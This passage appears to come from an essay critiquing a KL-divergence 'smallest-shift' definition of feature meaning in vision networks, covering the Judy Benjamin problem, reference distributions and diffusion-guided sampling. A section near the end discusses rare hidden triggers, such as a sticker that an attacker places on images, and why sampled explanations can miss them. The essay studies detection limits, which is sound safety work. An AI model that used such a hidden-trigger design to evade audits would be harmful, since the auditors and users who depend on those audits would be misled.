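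The case covers one feature, but it raises the general question of whether "activation level" means the score of a single image or the average score of a distribution. Zhou and colleagues sorted individual images by score. A mean constraint instead sets the average over a whole distribution to m, and the images in that distribution may look nothing like an individual image that scores m. In the tennis example, every image with an activation of 4 shows an empty court, but tilting to a mean of 4 gives 33% tennis balls, 17% empty courts and 50% images with no tennis.

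The generator treats the target partly as a level for each image to reach. Once an image's score passes a preset cap, the software stops pushing that image toward higher activation. A true mean constraint has no such cap, because a very high score on one image can offset a low score on another.

The theory does not determine m. In the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues matched the activation level of the top four dataset images, and EnergyDPS reached an average activation of 16.20 across 100 randomly selected features. These results therefore come from the high end of the range, where their own example suggests one kind of content may displace another.

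They also tried three guidance strengths on feature 81, the heart-shaped one, and generated 2,000 images at each. They compared each set with unguided images using Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features a separate vision network extracts from them.

| Images | Mean activation | KID from unguided images |
|---|---|---|
| Another unguided set | 0.001 | 0.32 |
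| Weak guidance | 6.17 | 29.7 |
| Medium guidance | 10.28 | 49.5 |
| Strong guidance | 16.17 | 64.7 |

The distance grows steadily with activation, as the theory predicts, but no level stands out as the one that gives the feature's meaning.

We could limit the divergence instead of the activation. In the tennis example, a limit of 1 nat gives a mean activation of 4.66, with 40% balls, 17% empty courts and 43% other images. This would make features with different activation ranges easier to compare, but 1 nat is as arbitrary as 5.2. We could also choose the level at which people best predict the feature's activations on new images. That would be a sensible way to design an explanation, though the best level might depend on the people and how many images they see.

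The court-and-ball case suggests describing the feature across its whole range rather than at a single target. Conditioning on each activation level separately is simpler than showing a series of tilted distributions with increasing means. Each tilted distribution would mix several levels, and the series would change if we rescaled the score. With conditioning, we would describe tennis balls at 10, empty courts at 4 and everything else at 0. Rescaling only relabels these levels, and if we also give their frequencies (2%, 8% and 90%), we can reconstruct the ordinary distribution exactly.

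This description is the table that introduced the invented feature, and we don't need a mean constraint to produce it. Activations in a real network are continuous, so we would have to group them into bands and choose the widths. Some bands might contain very few photographs. A generator could supply more examples for those bands, provided its images resemble the missing photographs.

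## The Judy Benjamin problem and conditional claims about features

People often interpret features conditionally. For example, they might say that a feature tracks tennis balls when the image shows a court, without saying what it does elsewhere. To turn this claim into a distribution, we could require three-quarters of the court images to contain a ball. Minimizing KL divergence under this requirement also changes the proportion of images that show a court, a side effect that philosophers have argued about since 1981.

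### A message from headquarters

*A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) takes its example from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin's patrol is lost during war games. The area is divided into a Blue half, which belongs to her own army, and a Red half, which belongs to the enemy. Each half contains a headquarters area and a Second Company area of equal size, and Judy thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four quarters. Before her radio fails, a duty officer tells her that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters area.

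*Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 1997) reports that most people think the officer's message should not change Judy's probability of being in Red territory, citing van Fraassen's informal surveys of seminar and conference audiences. The message is only about where she would be if she were in Red territory. Yet updating with MDI changes the probability that she is there.

| | Red, Second Company | Red, headquarters | Blue |
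|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Intuitive answer | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| MDI answer | 0.117 | 0.351 | 0.533 |

Under MDI, the probability of Red falls from 0.5 to about 0.467. It would fall by the same amount if the odds were 3 to 1 for Second Company, and only odds of 1 to 1 would leave it unchanged. More extreme odds lower it further. At 7 to 1 for headquarters, Judy's probability of being safe in Blue territory rises to 0.58, and it approaches 2/3 as the odds grow. Van Fraassen jokingly attributed this to "wishful thinking" caused by the danger of being near the enemy's headquarters.

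### Why Red becomes less probable

Let r be the new probability of Red. We can split the divergence between Judy's new and old distributions into a part for the two halves of the map and a part for the change within Red:

KL(new||old) = r log( r / 0.5 ) + (1 − r) log( (1 − r) / 0.5 ) + r × K.

Here K is the divergence of the new proportions within Red (3/4 and 1/4) from the old ones (1/2 and 1/2), which is 0.131 nats. Blue has no such term because the proportions within it don't change.

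The formula multiplies K by the new probability of Red, so moving probability to Blue makes the change within Red count for less. If we keep r at 0.5, the total is 0.0654 nats. If we lower r to 0.467, the first two terms rise slightly above zero, but the total falls to 0.0633. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives log( r / (1 − r) ) = −K, and for any starting probability the same calculation gives

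new odds of Red = old odds of Red × exp(−K).

In Judy's case, exp(−0.131) is 0.877, which lowers Red's probability from 0.5 to 0.467. K is positive whenever the proportions within Red change, so any such change lowers Red's probability. Shore and Johnson's subset independence axiom doesn't prevent this, because it preserves the ratio between the two Blue quarters but not Blue's total.

The effect depends on the order of the distributions. KL(old||new) weights the divergence within Red by the old probability of Red, which Judy can't lower. Douven and Romeijn (2011) point out in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* that minimizing this reversed divergence gives the intuitive answer. But it can't replace KL(new||old) everywhere. Under a threshold constraint, the reversed divergence is infinite for every candidate distribution, because every candidate gives zero probability to images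 that ordinarily occur.

Other divergences in the η family give different probabilities for Red, such as 0.444 at η = 1 and 0.483 at η = −0.5 (equivalent to using the Hellinger distance). Douven and Romeijn consider this variation a problem in its own right, since they see no principled grounds for choosing among the rules.

### Could the intuitive answer be wrong?

Van Fraassen presented the result as a problem for MDI, but added a footnote that may support the rule. It credits Peter Williams, who had defended MDI a year earlier, with an argument about the case where headquarters is certain given Red. Judy then knows that she isn't in the Red Second Company area, which is an event she can condition on. Removing that area, one of four equal quarters, leaves Blue with a probability of 2/3. The MDI answers approach the same value as headquarters approaches certainty. If Blue instead stayed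 at 1/2 for all other odds and jumped to 2/3 at certainty, a tiny change in the message would cause a large change in Judy's beliefs.

According to Grove and Halpern, the first principle in *A problem for relative information minimizers, continued* (van Fraassen, Hughes and Harman, 1986) is that any updating rule must agree with conditioning in the extreme cases. This principle rules out the intuitive answer, but it doesn't single out MDI, because a family of similar rules also satisfies it.

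The argument assumes that learning "if you are in Red territory, you are in the headquarters area" is the same as learning "you are not in the Red Second Company area". Douven and Romeijn dispute this with an example. Sarah and Marian plan to have sundowners (evening drinks) at the Westcliff hotel tomorrow. Sarah thinks it may rain, but that they could sit inside if it does. Marian learns from the hotel that a wedding party will occupy the inside area if it rains, and tells Sarah, "If it rains tomorrow, we cannot have sundowners at the Westcliff."

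Suppose Sarah gives rain a probability of 0.3, and drinks a probability of 0.9 if it rains. Conditioning on "it won't rain, or we can't have drinks" would lower her probability of rain to 0.04. But a wedding booking is no evidence about the weather, so she should keep her probability of rain at 0.3 and lower her probability of drinks given rain to 0.

In another of their examples, the probability of the "if" clause should change. Kate thinks Henry may have robbed a jeweller but strongly doubts that he would shoot anyone. An inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him. Kate reasonably becomes more confident that Henry isn't the robber. The inspector's sentence has the same form as Marian's, so we can't tell from the form alone which probability to hold fixed.

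Douven and Romeijn use Jeffrey's rule for cases like Judy's and include the unchanged probability of Red in the input. Judy assigns 0.5 to Blue, 0.375 to Red headquarters and 0.125 to Red Second Company, and keeps the proportions within each area. For cases where several beliefs compete, Douven and Romeijn propose a weighted Hellinger distance, with larger weights for the probabilities that a person is more reluctant to change. In one of their examples, the "if" clause starts with a probability of 0.80. Raising the weights on two of the four possibilities from 1 to 100 lowers its final probability from 0.71 to 0.13. They accept that choosing the weights may be a matter of judgment.

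### Conditioning on the message itself

Grove and Halpern look for an answer using only ordinary conditioning. They treat the message as a fact about what headquarters believes, rather than as an instruction to Judy about what to believe. Judy doesn't know what probabilities headquarters assigns to the four quarters, so she starts with a uniform distribution over all possible assignments. She can then treat the message as the event that headquarters' probability for the headquarters area, given Red, is within some small margin of 3/4.

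Under that uniform distribution, how headquarters divides Red is independent of how much probability it gives to Blue, so learning the division tells Judy nothing about that probability. If she trusts headquarters and adopts the average of the probabilities it might have, her probability for Blue remains 1/2 whatever odds she hears. This holds even for odds close to certainty, because learning that headquarters is almost sure of a claim is different from learning that the claim is true.

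The result assumes that headquarters can send only messages of this form. If the officer could have said other things, his choice of this message might itself be informative. The result also depends on which quantities we spread the probability uniformly over, since different choices can give different distributions over possible beliefs. Grove and Halpern offer their version as one plausible way to fill in what the story leaves out.

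If Judy knows that she is about to hear some odds other than 1 to 1, then under MDI her probability for Blue will rise whatever the odds are. No plan to condition on the message can have this result, as in the Friedman–Shimony objection. Grünwald and Halpern cite a stronger result by Teddy Seidenfeld, which shows that under very weak conditions, no larger space of possibilities makes conditioning agree with MDI when the message gives a conditional probability.

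Grünwald and Halpern show that the difficulty also arises with simpler messages. Suppose only two messages are possible, and each gives new probabilities for two overlapping events, such as "the photograph was taken outdoors" and "the photograph shows a dog". They prove that MDI can agree with conditioning only if, for each message, applying MDI to one of the two probabilities alone produces the other.

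Jeffrey's rule has a more useful guarantee. It agrees with conditioning if, within each category whose probability the message gives, every possibility was equally likely to lead to that message. This condition can fail too, but Grünwald and Halpern describe realistic ways of generating messages that satisfy it.

### Defenses of the MDI answer

The MDI answer is right for a different question, such as how many patrols to expect in Red when an army drops 1,000 at random and exactly three-quarters of those that land in Red happen to land in its headquarters area. By the conditional limit theorem, we should expect about 467 rather than 500. An uneven split is more likely among fewer patrols, so a batch with this split probably has fewer than 500 in Red.

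We can also divide the map into many small cells of equal size and consider every set of cells in which Red headquarters cells outnumber Red Second Company cells by three to one. If all these sets are equally likely, about 55% of the cells in a typical set are Blue. This raises the probability of Blue, as MDI does, but by more. But the officer didn't tell Judy about a batch of patrols or a random set of cells, so both calculations assume something that isn't in the story.

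Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, interprets Judy as charitably assuming that the officer's report leaves out nothing relevant, rather than as trying to be as uncertain as the evidence allows. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, responds with an example that favors the reversed divergence and proposes a different account of what the MDI answer assumes. Eva, Hartmann and Rad have also tried to justify the MDI answer. McCutcheon's *Eva, Hartmann and Rad on Kullback-Leibler Minimization* (2019) discusses problems in a proof version of their article, and they later addressed those problems.

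Huisman (2014), in *On Indeterminate Updating of Credences*, argues that the rational response to a message like Judy's is generally a family of probability distributions rather than a single one, and that the same applies to the other kinds of information for which people usually minimize KL divergence. This would suit an incomplete story, but it would also mean that such a constraint doesn't pick out one distribution as its meaning.

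These defenses offer little to someone interpreting a feature, who has neither an officer's report to read charitably nor a random batch in which three-quarters of the court images contain balls. The interpreter can still ask us to suppose that balls are this common on courts, and supposing doesn't require present probabilities to be an average of future ones. But if we suppose only that more courts have balls on them, we have no reason to suppose there are fewer courts.

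### A conditional claim about the tennis feature

In the tennis example, courts appear in 10% of the images, and one-fifth of the court images contain a ball. We want three-quarters of them to contain one, so court images with a ball must be three times as common as those without. To write this as a mean constraint, we score each image 1 if it shows a court with a ball, −3 if it shows a court without one, and 0 if it shows no court. The average score is zero exactly when the requirement holds. Van Fraassen rewrote the officer's message as an expected value in the same way.

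The old proportions within courts are 0.20 and 0.80, and the new ones are 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence of the new proportions from the old, K, is 0.70 nats. MDI multiplies the odds of a court image by exp(−K), which is about 0.50, so the share of court images falls from 10% to 5.2%. The table shows the results for other requirements.

| Required share of court images with a ball | Tennis ball on a court | Empty court | Everything else | All court images |
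|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.087 | 0.908 | 9.2% |
| 20%, as in ordinary images | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.900 | 10.0% |
| 50% | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.918 | 8.2% |
| 75% | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.948 | 5.2% |
| 100% | 0.022 | 0 | 0.978 | 2.2% |

Courts become rarer whether we require more balls on them or fewer. We wanted the distribution to show what excites the feature on courts, but at 75% the feature's mean activation is 0.44, compared with 0.52 for ordinary images.

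The side effect also distorts comparisons between contexts. Suppose another 10% of images show dogs, half of them wearing collars, and we interpret a feature as tracking balls on courts and collars on dogs. We require three-quarters of the images in each context to contain the relevant object. The change within dog images is the same as in Judy's Red territory, so K is only 0.13 nats for dogs, compared with 0.70 for courts. Under MDI, dogs make up 9.4% of images and courts 5.3%, so a viewer would see fewer examples of the context where we required the larger change.

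### When a feature's own activation has this effect

Tilting by the tennis feature's activation doesn't reduce the share of courts. If a score is zero outside some context, tilting multiplies the odds of that context by the average of exp(β s(x)) over the ordinary images within it. When the score is never negative, this average is at least 1. For example, tilting to a mean activation of 5.2 raises the share of courts from 10% to 62%.

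Zhou and colleagues allow negative scores in their theory, but in their experiments the score is in effect never negative. So the Judy Benjamin problem doesn't affect the explanations they generated from single SAE features.

A feature with no negative activations can still have this problem. Imagine a neuron with an activation of 10 on tennis balls, 0 on empty courts and 3 on everything else. Subtracting 3 from every activation leaves the tilted distribution unchanged, because the extra factor cancels when we normalize. The scores are then 7, −3 and 0, and a small tilt lowers the share of empty courts. SAE features are safer because they are exactly zero on most images, so no context can score below the rest.

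A probe is a direction in a network's activity that researchers find by training a simple classifier, for instance to separate courts with balls from empty courts. Its score is positive for one group and negative for the other. Suppose a probe gives balls a score of 1, empty courts −1 and everything else 0, and its mean over ordinary images is −0.06.

| Target mean for the probe's score | Tennis ball on a court | Empty court | All court images |
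|---|---|---|---|
| −0.06, as in ordinary images | 0.020 | 0.080 | 10.0% |
| 0 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 8.2% |
| 0.06 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 10.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.501 | 0.001 | 50.2% |

As the target rises, courts first become rarer and then more common. In general, when a score is zero outside a context, tilting toward higher scores can reduce the context's share only if the ordinary images within it have a negative average score. If some of those images have positive scores, a strong enough tilt reverses the reduction.

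Whether the reduction is misleading depends on what the zeros represent. If we ran the probe on photographs of kitchens and forests and found scores near zero, those photographs do score higher than empty courts, and a distribution tilted toward high scores should favor them. But if we trained and tested the probe only on courts, we have no evidence about what its score means in a kitchen. A zero there only records that the probe's interpretation doesn't cover kitchens. The zeros in the artificial score for "on courts, it tracks balls" are of this second kind, so we learn nothing about the feature from the resulting reduction in the probability of courts.

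### What to hold fixed

We can prevent the side effect by adding a second constraint. Here are three distributions in which three-quarters of the court images contain balls.

| What we hold fixed | Tennis ball on a court | Empty court | Everything else | KL divergence from p, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.948 | 0.052 |
| The share of courts, 10% | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.900 | 0.070 |
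| The share of tennis balls, 2% | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.973 | 0.060 |

In the second row, we suppose that people leave balls on more of the courts they photograph. In the third, we suppose that they take fewer photographs of empty courts, much as Kate kept her opinion about the shooting and revised her opinion about the robbery. The second row is the natural choice for the claim "on courts, it tracks balls", because that claim is only about what varies on courts and gives no reason to change how common courts are.

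Zhou and colleagues' solution for an added caption requirement already provides the mathematics for this, with one exponential factor for each constraint. The first constraint can use the artificial score, and the second can require courts to make up at least 10% of images. The second factor then doubles the probability of every court image relative to the others, which cancels the halving caused by the conditional requirement. The result is the distribution that Jeffrey's rule gives.

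They introduced this solution as a warning, because an outside objective can dominate the explanation. In one demonstration, they generated four images whose activations stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while a score for how well the image matched a caption rose from 4 to 41, and the content of the images changed greatly. Holding courts at 10% is milder, since it preserves an ordinary proportion instead of pushing the images toward new content. But someone still has to decide which images count as courts, and the feature doesn't determine that.

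If we only want to know what the feature responds to on courts, we don't need the other 90% of images. All three rows of the table contain three court images with balls for every one without, and they differ only in how many other images they include. We can restrict the collection to ordinary court images, one-fifth of which contain balls, and tilt it by the feature's own activation. With β ≈ 0.41, three-quarters of the images in the tilted sample contain balls. We could show this sample next to a sample of ordinary court images so that people can see what has changed. Both samples consist entirely of court images, so the share of courts can't shift. This amounts to replacing the reference distribution of ordinary photographs of everything with one of ordinary photographs of courts.

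## The choice of reference distribution

The smallest-shift definition starts from a reference distribution p, so a feature's meaning is relative to p. If we replace photographs of everything with photographs of courts, the tennis feature gets a different explanation, although the network has not changed. Here are the tilted distributions with a mean activation of 3.2 for three collections of photographs.

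| Collection | Balls, empty courts and other images in the collection | Tennis ball on a court, after tilting | Empty court, after tilting | Everything else, after tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 0.02, 0.08, 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| A tennis club's archive | 0.05, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| A real-estate agency's listings | 0, 0.05, 0.95 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Someone who saw the first sample would probably mention tennis balls, while the club's archive suggests a court feature. The agency's listings show no balls, so no distribution tilted from them can include one. If we raise the target to 5.2, no distribution tilted from the listings can reach it, because none of their photographs has an activation above 4.

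### Candidates for p

The network's training data is a natural choice for learning what the feature came to track during training. Deployment data is better for learning what the feature will respond to in use. For example, a hospital that runs a network on X-rays learns little from an explanation based on holiday photographs. But companies often keep both kinds of data private, and deployment data doesn't exist until the network is in use.

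Researchers often use a curated dataset such as ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. Its frequencies depend on which categories its creators included and how many photographs they gathered for each. A generative model can stand in for such a dataset and supply new images where it has few, but the model's frequencies come from its training images.

Zhou and colleagues use a generator trained on ImageNet, and they trained the transcoder that defines their features on a million ImageNet images. This makes p a sensible match for the features, but neither necessarily represents the images used to train DINOv3 or the images it will process in use.

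The transcoder's training data helps determine which features there are to interpret. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares SAEs trained on different data for a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. An SAE trained on web text failed to break the model's "refusal direction", a pattern of activity linked to declining requests, into a few interpretable features. An SAE trained on chat data did better. Changing p afterwards can't add a feature that the SAE never found.

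*FaithfulSAE* (2025) argues that unfamiliar training data gives an SAE "fake features" that reflect the dataset more than the model, and proposes training on text that the model itself generates. So a model's own output is another candidate for p, though not for DINOv3, which doesn't generate images. An SAE's features also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only those weights, and in one large SAE just 30% of the features recurred.

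### The case for natural images

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for using natural images. People can see what the images contain, and DINOv3 is itself a model of natural images, so expressing a feature in images loses less than translating it into words. They don't equate interpretability with realism. Where people can't read the raw data, they would define p over something related that people can read. Their example is full-waveform inversion, which maps underground rock from recorded vibrations. In that case, p could be a distribution over maps of wave speed in the rock. To interpret a network that takes the recordings as input, we would have to simulate the recording each map produces.

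These reasons help us decide what kind of object p should cover, but they hardly constrain the frequencies p should assign. All three collections in the table consist of natural photographs that anyone can understand, yet they lead to different explanations.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image reference may favor plausible-looking images and miss unnatural evidence that affects the model. They describe their approach as an approximation to human-understandable interpretation. The missed evidence could matter for security, since an attacker who controls the pixels can use unnatural images.

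### Replacing the image generator with a face generator

To test how much the reference matters, Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet generator with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. They scored the results with QualiCLIP and NRQM, two programs that rate an image's quality without comparing it to an original. The table includes the rival methods MACO, which optimizes pixels, and DiffExplainer, which optimizes a text prompt for an image generator.

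| Method | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|
| EnergyDPS, ImageNet generator | 0.579 | 6.782 |
| EnergyDPS, face generator | 0.479 | 6.742 |
| MACO | 0.423 | 4.487 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.326 | 6.746 |

They conclude that we should understand the explanations relative to the chosen generator, and that a narrow generator can distort them. That is right, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Neither program takes the feature or its activation into account, so a flawless portrait gets the same score whether the feature responds to faces or to tennis courts. The drop in QualiCLIP suggests that the face generator's images looked worse, although NRQM barely changed. Neither score measures whether viewers would have named the features differently.

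The face generator even beats both rivals on QualiCLIP. If the score measured how well images explain a feature, a generator that had learned only faces would explain 100 randomly selected features better than either rival. Having people predict activations from each generator's images would test explanation more directly.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they choose images to show an animal. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) analyzed recordings from 449 sites in a region of the macaque brain known for responding to faces. The images included 447 faces and 932 other objects. Besides faces, they found patterns of activity for keyboard keys, round objects and written characters, which an experiment with only faces couldn't have revealed.

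### One neuron, several apparent meanings

The BERT experiment mentioned in the opening section tested whether a unit's apparent meaning changes with the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model. The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, while those from novels described characters pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

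Two people then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets for neurons and in 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections.

Differences in activation level may explain part of this. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten highest activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. Tilting both collections to the same mean activation would remove some of that difference, but it wouldn't make the collections alike. A simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from, using only BERT's activity.

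Some patterns did hold across collections. For 23% to 30% of the word–neuron pairs within a single collection, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four collections, but that is still far more than we would expect if the trends were unrelated coincidences.

### SAE features on unfamiliar data

SAE features can also behave differently on new data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examined features that separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Features that did well on one dataset varied greatly in performance on others, and the usual way of choosing a feature could fail even when a good one was available. In vision, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge whether the labels of the most active features matched the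 image. The labels matched less often for out-of-distribution images than for in-distribution ones, and the gap was larger in later layers.

A broken correlation is one possible cause. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of an SAE trained on data in which profession and gender are strongly correlated. The same feature might have a different function on inputs where that correlation no longer holds. Tilting can't break such a correlation, so it can't separate the ball from the court if p contains no balls off the court.

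There is also evidence that features can carry over to other kinds of data. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet first released in 2024, found that SAE features learned only from text also responded appropriately to images. The study calls this a cause for optimism but warns against inferring too much from it. Interpretability can support claims about safety in deployment only if the analysis holds on data unlike the data used to develop it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that training an SAE to reconstruct activity doesn't guarantee this.

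A feature's effect on the output can also seem to change while its activations stay the same. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) adjusted the decoders of SAEs and transcoders to new kinds of text but left the encoders alone. In one example, where GPT-2 was about to predict "American", the total amount by which three features favored nationality words over other words was −0.55 with the original decoder and +1.39 with the adjusted one. Because the activations are the same, the smallest-shift definition gives each feature the same meaning with either decoder, whatever p we choose. The example covers only one prompt, but it shows that matching p to deployment doesn't capture every effect of a change in data.

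Researchers can at least check whether an explanation holds when the sample changes. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, resampled the images used to label vision neurons 100 times and recorded how often each label came up. This exposes labels that depend on a few photographs. But every resample comes from the same collection, so the check can't show which labels a different collection would produce. The protocol in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) instead repeats the search for relevant neurons on separate datasets and models, and flags a concern if the results barely overlap.

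### A rare trigger

Suppose there is a fourth kind of image, such as a photograph with a particular sticker in one corner. These images have a total probability of one in a billion under p and an activation of 20, twice that of a tennis ball. With β ≈ 0.398, as before, tilting makes them about 1,200 times as common, but they still make up only about one in 800,000 images. A large enough β would make them common.

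| β | Mean activation | Share of images that are triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.398 | 5.2 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 1.0 | 9.9 | 1 in 900 |
| 1.5 | 11.4 | 1 in 7 |
| 1.68 | 15.0 | 1 in 2 |

Conditioning on an activation above 15 would show nothing except triggers. If p ruled the trigger out entirely, however, neither method could show it.

Finding the trigger is harder than this comparison suggests, because an interpreter who hasn't seen it has no reason to try a cutoff of 15 or a mean above 10. A random collection of a million photographs has a 0.1% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at β ≈ 0.398, we would need to generate about 2.5 million images. EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image on one high-end GPU, so generating them would take about seven and a half years. This estimate also assumes that the generator gives the trigger the right probability, which it could hardly learn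 from a million photographs.

A trigger can be harmful without having a high activation. If its activation were 4, the same as an empty court's, it would make up one in 80 million of the images at that level. Tilting and conditioning both preserve this proportion, so no choice of β or cutoff would reveal the trigger. Preserving proportions within an activation level also prevented a misleading surplus of yellow balls.

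### Claims that a feature is harmless

A sample of tennis photographs therefore can't show that a feature has no rare or harmful function. If none of a million random photographs has an activation above 15, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million do, but the trigger is 3,000 times rarer than that.

A trigger that is rare under p may also still matter in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that large-scale use can make low-probability events certain to happen eventually. A service that processes ten million images a day would meet the trigger about once every hundred days, even without attackers. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that a change in the inputs can make rare failures much more likely. If attackers put the sticker on one in a thousand images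 and we use the resulting distribution as p, tilting to a mean of 5.2 gives a sample in which one in seven images is a trigger.

In Wu and Hilton's experiments with small language models, searching for inputs that trigger a rare output gave better estimates of its probability than extrapolating from the model's ordinary behavior. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that for the rarest outputs, input search often finds no example and gives an estimate of zero.

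Another approach is to set a series of activation levels and estimate the chance of reaching each from the one below. In the tennis example, 10% of images have an activation above 0. Of those, 20% have an activation above 4, and of those, one in 20 million exceeds 10. This approach helps when some images lie partway to the trigger, but here no image has an activation between 10 and 20, so the last step is still extremely unlikely.

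SAEs may also represent rare triggers poorly. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that most features that fail to reappear when researchers retrain an SAE respond to rare surface forms in text. These features contribute little to the SAE's reconstruction or the model's predictions. But a small average contribution could still be large on the few inputs that matter.

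### Can any account do without a background distribution?

A defender of the smallest-shift definition can reply that every account of content needs a background distribution, and some philosophical accounts do use background probabilities to define what a state represents. Even someone who calls a feature a "tennis ball feature" has some range of ordinary inputs in mind, which excludes most of the pixel patterns that a network could receive. The smallest-shift definition at least makes that range explicit.

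Any summary short enough to read has to give some inputs more weight than others, which is a good answer to the complaint that the reference distribution p makes meaning relative. But it doesn't tell us which p to use. Training data, deployment data and an attacker's images are suited to different questions, and needing some reference distribution doesn't make ImageNet the right one for all of them.

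Some facts about a feature also don't depend on the reference distribution p. The activation on a photograph of a tennis ball is 10 whichever collection the photograph comes from. A single example can prove that some image drives the feature to 20, whatever p is. Samples from p can't prove that no image does, because that is a claim about every possible input. They can support a narrower claim, such as "On photographs like those in ImageNet, this feature rarely responds to anything except tennis," but that doesn't cover the case where someone sends a different kind of image.

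## What the generated images show

After we choose a feature, a constraint and a reference distribution, we still need images from the tilted distribution. In the tennis example, we could get them by filtering a collection of photographs. For a mean activation of 5.2, we would keep every photograph of a tennis ball, about one in 11 of the empty courts and about one in 54 of the other photographs. The photographs we kept would be an exact sample from the tilted distribution, but we would have discarded about 96% of the collection.

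For a rare feature, sorting would discard nearly every image. Feature 81, the heart-shaped one, has an average activation of only about 0.001 on unguided images. Zhou and colleagues therefore steer the generator toward the feature. This produces strongly activating images with little computation, but the mixture of images is right only if the steering is accurate.

### Diffusion sampling

The generator is a diffusion model, a neural network trained to estimate original photographs from copies with varying amounts of random noise added. Because training penalizes squared error, the ideal estimate is the average of all the photographs that could have produced the noisy copy, weighted by how probable each one is given that copy. This average is blurry when the noise is heavy and close to a single photograph when the noise is light.

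To generate an image, we start from pure noise and estimate the clean image. We then move a little way toward the estimate, add a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeat until no noise is left.

The estimate also tells us which direction makes a noisy image more probable. This direction is called the score, and it is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density of noisy images. (It has nothing to do with the activation score.) Let a be a number that falls from 1 for a clean image to almost 0 for pure noise. Tweedie's formula, which Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, use in their account of these methods, gives

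clean estimate = ( x + (1 − a) × score at x ) / √a.

With the correct score at every noise level, the procedure produces samples from p. To sample from a different distribution, we have to change the score.

### How EnergyDPS steers the image

EnergyDPS adapts diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which Chung and colleagues developed for restoring damaged images. In a restoration, DPS nudges the developing image toward agreement with, say, a blurred photograph. Zhou and colleagues replace that agreement with the feature's activation. Each step works as follows:

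1. Estimate the clean image from the current noisy one.
2. Run the estimate through the vision network and compute its activation score.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel of the noisy image would alter that score.
4. Take an ordinary denoising step, then shift the result in the direction that raises the score.

The method works for any feature whose score has a gradient, and it needs no new training. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues had already used this kind of guidance in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (2023) to generate images that strongly excite models of neurons in the macaque visual cortex.

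In theory, β and the noise level determine the size of the shift. In the experiments, Zhou and colleagues took the step sizes from DPS and tuned the guidance to reach a chosen activation, so we don't know which β, if any, the images correspond to. They also added the cap mentioned earlier, which skips the shift at any step where the estimated clean image already scores high enough.

### The theorem and the shortcut

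Zhou and colleagues prove that a diffusion model can sample exactly from the tilted distribution if we add the right correction to its score at every noise level. To find the correction for a noisy image x, we consider all the clean images that x could become. We compute exp( β s ) for each and average the results:

h(x) = the average of exp( β s(clean image) ), given x.

The correction is the gradient of log h(x). *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) derives the same factor for general rewards. Computing it would require many clean images for every intermediate noisy image, which is far too slow.

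EnergyDPS instead averages the clean images and scores that average, the clean estimate. It uses the gradient of β s(clean estimate), which generally differs from the gradient of log h(x) because h(x) is the average of exp(β s) over the clean images.

Suppose a noisy image will become either a picture of a tennis ball, with an activation of 10, or another picture, with an activation of 0. Suppose also, generously, that the activation of the blurred average is proportional to the chance of a ball. The table shows how strongly each method favors noisy images that are more likely to become a ball, using β ≈ 0.398.

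| Chance of becoming a ball | Exact correction favors the higher chance by | Shortcut favors it by |
|---|---|---|
| 20% rather than 10% | 1.84 | 1.49 |
| 90% rather than 80% | 1.12 | 1.49 |

The shortcut is too weak when a ball is unlikely and too strong when a ball is already likely. If the network doesn't respond to faint, blurred balls, the shortcut gives no push in the first row.

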